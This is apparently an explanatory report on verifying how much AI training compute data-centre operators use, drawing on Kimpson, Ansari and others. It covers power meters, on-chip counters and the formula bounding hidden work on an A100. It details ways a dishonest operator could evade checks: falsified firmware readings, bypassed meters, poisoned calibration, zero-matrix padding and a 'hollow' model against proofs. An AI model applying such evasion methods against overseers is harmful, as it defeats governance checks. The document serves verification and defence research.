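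Re-running a job confirms that the declared data and starting point lead to the declared result, but it doesn't show when or where the job originally ran. An operator could submit checkpoints from an old run as this month's work and use the chips for something else. So the verifier also has to connect the job to the measured machines, perhaps by matching its steps to the bursts of gradient traffic on the network.

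The verifier can check serving the same way, by re-running a random sample of logged requests and comparing the answers with the logged ones. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 810 billion operations to generate each token, so 10 trillion verified output tokens account for at least 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Pointless requests also count as serving, because the chips executed them. But if the answers became training data for a new model, those operations count toward that model under EU guidance, and the verifier should not subtract them from the new model's total.

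### Workloads split across sites

A total from one site does not bound a workload that also ran elsewhere. For a workload spread over several sites, the verifier has to add up what each site could have contributed:

upper bound on the workload = sum over all sites of (upper bound on the site's total − lower bounds on its verified other work)

If the workload could have used up to 47 units at one site and up to 20 at another, it could have used up to 67 in total. For a site without meters, the verifier can use the capacity limit instead. A site with 10,000 H100s running at the 16-bit peak for 90 days could contribute as many as 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than seven times the EU threshold. If there may be sites the verifier does not know about, the verifier can set an upper limit only on the part of the workload that ran at known sites.

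Network traffic may not reveal that a workload is split between sites, because some training methods need very little communication between them. A registry shared by many cloud companies could link the parts of a declared job, but would not help with undeclared parts.

A workload can also be split over time. A developer can pause a run, copy the latest checkpoint to another data centre and continue there. The checkpoint may also come from another company. Under the EU guidelines, the operations used to train existing parameters count towards a new model that starts from them. A developer who builds a new model on the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B therefore starts with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. Measurements at the developer's own site would not include those operations, so the verifier also has to find out where the parameters came from.

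## How much undeclared work the measurements leave possible

An operator that wants to hide work can mislabel its jobs, falsify some of the measurements, or run its declared work in a way that leaves energy and machine time for something else. How much it could hide depends on which readings the verifier can trust and how much the verifier knows about the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues have calculated this for power readings on one type of chip.

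### Readings from inside and outside the chip

The chip's own readings are the most detailed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic over its links to other chips. But the operator controls the firmware and software that carry these readings to the verifier, so a dishonest operator could send readings from a job that used less compute. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest basis for metering a dishonest operator's compute, because chip designers meant them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware.

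A verifier can own an external instrument and read it directly, but the readings lack detail. A power meter, for example, cannot distinguish arithmetic from data movement, or one number format from another.

| Reading | What it records | How an operator could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance counters | Instructions, matrix-unit activity, bytes moved | Change the firmware or the reporting software |
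| On-chip power sensor | Power of one GPU | Change the software or short-circuit the measuring resistors |
| External power meter | Power of a chip, server or building | Run a cable around the meter or tamper with it |
| Network tap | Data passing between machines | Send misleading data or use an untapped link |

Calibrating a meter on the operator's machines can mislead a verifier even if the meter's readings are accurate. Kimpson tested this on the monitor that compares a chip's current with recordings of its declared work. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one disguised training run completely. The monitor also raised fewer alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have had no sign of the problem.

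### What tamper-resistant readings would require

A chip can sign its readings with a secret cryptographic key, which lets the verifier detect any later change. The signature does not help if the reading was already false when the chip signed it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that designers must protect both the path from the counters to the secure part of the chip and the connections between the chip and other components.

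The chip also needs physical protection. One proposal is to generate the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the chip's enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes those variations, so the chip can no longer reproduce the key or read anything encrypted with it. Electronic intrusion detectors are an alternative, but they need constant power, including during shipping.

Ansari describes three designs for a compute meter on the chip. The cheapest adapts the existing counters. A more ambitious one spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, and the third uses a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor every instruction and data transfer. Ansari found no working prototypes of on-chip metering, and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it. It would take another four years before enough of the new chips were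 in use.

The security features of current chips are not a reliable basis for these measurements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the technologies that Intel and AMD use to protect confidential computing and verify hardware. Software updates cannot fix flaws in the circuits, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

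External meters are easier to secure, because manufacturers can keep them simple and operators can add them to existing machines. Inspectors can check seals and camera recordings for signs of tampering. Ansari recommends this tamper-evident standard, similar to the one used in nuclear inspections, over trying to make hardware that nobody can break into. Metering every data-centre chip would still take millions of devices. One meter per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

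A verifier facing a dishonest operator cannot currently rely on the chip's own readings. Kimpson and colleagues note that doing so would require protected reading paths and verified monitoring firmware, which do not yet exist. They therefore calculate what a verifier could conclude from an external power meter.

### Unexplained energy and unused machine time

The calculation assumes that nobody can falsify the meter and that the declared work ran in its declared number format. The operator controls everything else, including the data values, the clock speed and the chip's idle state. Undeclared work must fit within two limits, and the smaller one is the bound.

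Energy use sets the first limit on undeclared work. The verifier can object only if the meter shows more energy than the declared work could have used, and that limit has to allow for data that takes a lot of energy to process. An operator could therefore run the declared work on data that takes little, such as matrices full of zeros, and use the remaining energy for undeclared work without exceeding the limit.

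The second limit is machine time. Undeclared operations must run in the time that the declared work leaves free, although they may use a faster number format. As shares of the chip's capacity in the declared format, the limits are

energy limit = (u × (H − L) + D ÷ F) ÷ c

time limit = (1 − u) × g

undeclared work ≤ the smaller of the two

| Term | Meaning | Value for the A100 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
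| u | Declared work as a share of capacity | 0.42 in the worst case | The operator's choice |
| H, L | Highest and lowest energy per declared operation | 2.19 and 1.10 pJ | Measured on 16-bit work |
| c | Lowest energy that each undeclared operation adds | 0.51 pJ | Measured on 8-bit zeros |
| D | Highest minus lowest overhead power | 41.2 W | Measured, then widened for an assumed 5% meter error |
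| F | Peak rate in the declared format | 312 trillion per second | Published by NVIDIA |
| g | Peak rate of the undeclared format ÷ F | 2 | Published by NVIDIA |

Suppose an operator declares 131 trillion 16-bit operations per second on an A100, which is 42% of the peak. The difference between 2.19 and 1.10 pJ per operation leaves 143 W unexplained, and the overhead range adds 41 W. At 0.51 pJ each, those 184 W are enough for 361 trillion undeclared 8-bit operations per second. The declared work takes at least 42% of the time. If the chip ran at its 8-bit peak for the remaining 58%, it could average up to 362 trillion undeclared operations per second over the whole period.

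Both limits therefore come to about 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit capacity, the most this formula allows at any level of declared work. They can exceed the 16-bit capacity because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An experiment by the same group showed that it is physically possible to hide work equal to at least 0.41 times the 16-bit capacity.

Declaring less work leaves more free time but less unexplained energy. With no declared work, the overhead range still allows undeclared work of up to 0.26. The bound is zero at full utilization, because no time is left, and 0.4 at 80%, but large training runs rarely get near 80%. Meta reported 38–43% utilization for Llama 3.1 405B, close to the level at which the most undeclared work could be hidden on an A100. An honest operator running an ordinary job may therefore be unable to show that it isn't also doing a lot of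 undeclared work.

The bound may be too high, because the formula takes the worst value of each term separately and a chip may not be able to reach all of those values at once. Replacing the published peak rates with the fastest rates that Kimpson and colleagues achieved would lower the bound to 0.91, but an operator might have faster programs.

### What further knowledge contributes

Kimpson and colleagues then add information and assumptions one at a time. Each row of the table also includes the conditions from the rows above it.

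| Additional condition | Change in the formula | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the power reading and the declared format | None | 1.16 |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work at a known clock setting | H − L falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work matches one of two tested transformer configurations | c rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip is in use throughout | D falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

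Re-running helps because the verifier measures how much energy the declared data takes, so the operator can no longer overstate it. Some uncertainty remains because no two machines use exactly the same energy. The 0.05 pJ allowance for this is an assumption. The 2–3% differences between individual A100s correspond to an allowance of 0.02–0.04 pJ, which gives a bound of 0.29 to 0.32. If the verifier's hardware came from another manufacturer, the uncertainty might be 0.2 pJ, which would raise the bound to 0.54.

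The next reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, is the largest in proportion and the easiest to dispute. The figure of 0.51 pJ comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues replace it with 2.53 pJ, the lower confidence limit from their tests of a real model layer. They measured this energy, but they assume that the operator would hide work of the same kind, and the verifier has learned nothing more about what ran.

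Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that every useful program takes this much energy. If a program needed only 1 pJ per operation, the same formula would give 0.18 instead of 0.071. An operator would have a strong reason to look for such a program, and nobody has systematically searched for the lowest energy that useful AI work can take.

The last reduction lowers the bound to 0.059 by excluding overhead readings from a cold chip, since a chip busy with declared work cannot be cold. The remaining overhead range still accounts for about 70% of the bound. A trusted measurement of the overhead would leave only the meter's error and lower the bound to 0.030.

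Kimpson and colleagues also consider the case where the undeclared work is known to run in a 16-bit format. The bound is then 0.66 without re-running and 0.23 with it. They argue that an operator secretly training a frontier model would probably need 16-bit numbers, because training one in 8-bit integers is impractical. This argument is less convincing for newer chips, which can also train models with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

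### The missing clock reading

Every bound below 1.16 that involves re-running requires the verifier to know the clock speed at which the operator ran the declared work. No verifier can yet meet this requirement. The clock speed affects the voltage and therefore the energy per operation, and a power meter measures neither clock speed nor voltage.

A verifier that doesn't know the operator's clock speed can re-run the declared work on its own chip and measure the energy, but the operator may have used less energy by running the same work at a lower voltage. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that the energy could differ by a factor of about 1.5. If the highest plausible figure is 2.19 pJ, for example, the lowest is 1.46 pJ, and the formula gives a bound of 0.98, so re-running the work achieves very little. The later reductions also depend on knowing the clock speed, since Kimpson and colleagues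 add them to a case in which the verifier already knows it.

A verifier might eventually learn the clock speed in one of three ways, none of which is ready for use. The chip could report it through a path that the operator cannot falsify, or the data centre could lock all its chips to an agreed speed. An antenna beside the rack could also detect it, because a circuit gives off radio waves at its clock frequency and at multiples of it. Researchers have already measured magnetic signals from the power circuits of GPUs. Once the verifier knew the clock speed, it could look up the voltage in the chip's table of voltages and frequencies.

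The starting figure of 1.16 is also less reliable because the clock speed is unknown. Kimpson and colleagues measured the A100 at a nearly constant clock speed, but a real operator could change it, which would widen the range of energy per declared operation and perhaps lower the minimum for undeclared work. As a rough calculation, varying the voltage by 10% either way and scaling every energy per operation with the square of the voltage would raise the bound to about 1.5. The 1.16 bound therefore applies to the laboratory conditions and is not guaranteed to hold if the operator controls the clock.

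### From one chip to a data centre

All the measurements come from one GPU model, one driver version and one cluster. The formula should apply to other chips, but with different numbers. A real verifier would have to replace the A100's own energy counter with a meter on the power feed. That meter would have some calibration error and would also record power-supply losses and cooling, which would widen the overhead range and raise the bound on undeclared work.

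There is no version of the bound for a whole facility. The operator decides how to spread the declared work across thousands of chips, which may run at different levels of utilization and in different formats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a simplified example of how this freedom could help a cheat. Suppose the power readings of two servers are each consistent with two kinds of work:

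| | Work of type A | Work of type B |
|---|---|---|
| First server | 100 operations | 200 operations |
| Second server | 200 operations | 100 operations |

The operator could declare 100 operations of each type by claiming that the first server did type A and the second did type B. The servers could actually have swapped jobs and done 200 of each, leaving 200 operations undeclared. The proposed remedy is to reject any declaration if another assignment of the same jobs would have produced more work from the same readings. Operators usually want the more productive assignment already, so this rule should place little burden on honest ones.

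A bound that is a fraction also allows more hidden work in a larger facility. The table shows how much hidden work the A100 bounds would allow in clusters running for 90 days, if the same fractions held for every chip.

| Bound | 10,000 A100s | 100,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations | 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations |
| 0.34 | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 8.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.059 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

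In the smaller cluster, re-running at a known clock speed would be just enough to rule out a hidden run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but even the lowest bound would not rule one out in the larger cluster.

The assumption that all the declared work really ran matters more as the bound gets smaller. Re-running a random sample of the declared work can leave a few percent of it unconfirmed. If an operator falsely declared work equal to 5% of the chip's capacity, the energy allowed for that work could instead run undeclared transformer work equal to roughly 4% of capacity. That would raise the lowest bound from 0.059 to about 0.10.

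Cryptographic proofs could help confirm declarations, but they have gaps too. Zero-knowledge proofs let an operator prove that a model produced a certain output without revealing the model. Kimpson and colleagues cite an attack that passes such a check by using a "hollow" model, whose weights make the computation trivial.

Nobody has measured how much memory or network readings would lower the bound. In this formula, an added reading lowers the bound only if it narrows one of the terms or reduces the machine time that undeclared work could have used. Knowing where the data came from would not help much with large matrix multiplications, because the data's source changed their energy by only 4% on the A100. Memory readings could help more if the undeclared work moved a lot of data, since the verifier could compare the total traffic with the re-run job's traffic. Network readings would miss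 undeclared work that stayed on one server.

### Several layers of verification

Kimpson and colleagues cite the weak result for power alone as a reason to measure other things too. They suggest metering different parts of the chip separately, taking temperature and radio measurements, and locking the clocks.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes going further and combining six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

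- security features built into the chips
- network taps
- external sensors, such as power meters, together with partial re-running of declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services.

How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails for the same reasons as the first. If two layers each had a 70% chance of detecting a violation and failed for unrelated reasons, at least one would detect it 91% of the time. If they always failed together, that figure would stay at 70%. Readings that pass through the same software could easily fail together, but a power meter and a whistleblower are less likely to.

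The sensor layer can also include a check on machine time that does not depend on energy per operation. The verifier calculates how many chip-hours the declared job would need at the best utilization such jobs can achieve, then asks what the remaining hours were used for. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours. At the 558 TFLOP/s per chip that another developer reached on a much smaller cluster, Meta's reported operations would need only 18.9 million. That would leave 11.9 million hours unexplained, enough for 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations at the 16-bit peak, which is more than the declared run used.

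A verifier using this check could therefore accuse an honest operator whose software is slow of hiding a large run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests setting a realistic expected utilization for the job and offering technical help to operators who cannot reach it. A verifier could also compare the job's pattern of power use with the expected one. But an operator might be able to compress a job into fewer hours without changing the pattern, and nobody has established how difficult this would be.

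Using different checks together can also reduce how much useful work an operator can hide. In a separate study, Kimpson and colleagues found that the best disguise against a building's power meter needed 93–267% more compute in small experiments. If an energy bound limited hidden work to 0.34 of the operator's capacity and the disguise needed 93% more compute, the hidden work would be equivalent to only about 0.18 of capacity in ordinary training. This calculation is illustrative because the two studies used different machines and assumptions, and nobody has tested the checks together.

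*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how some of these layers could fit together. Network taps let the verifier hold the operator to a fixed record of what its machines exchanged, while the operator keeps the data. The verifier can later demand a random sample of this data to be checked in a secure environment that reveals only the agreed results. Repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring protect the system, so neither side has to trust complex hardware supplied by the other. The only parts both sides must trust are analogue components simple enough to inspect.

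The layers that rely on people need much less new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 222 core contributors to Llama 3, and an undeclared project of similar size would involve about as many people, any of whom might notice and report it. People might also reveal attempts to tamper with the meters. But an operator could restrict a secret project to a few loyal employees, and such a project may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. According to the proposal, operators will probably be able to get around the chip and sensor layers until those technologies improve substantially.
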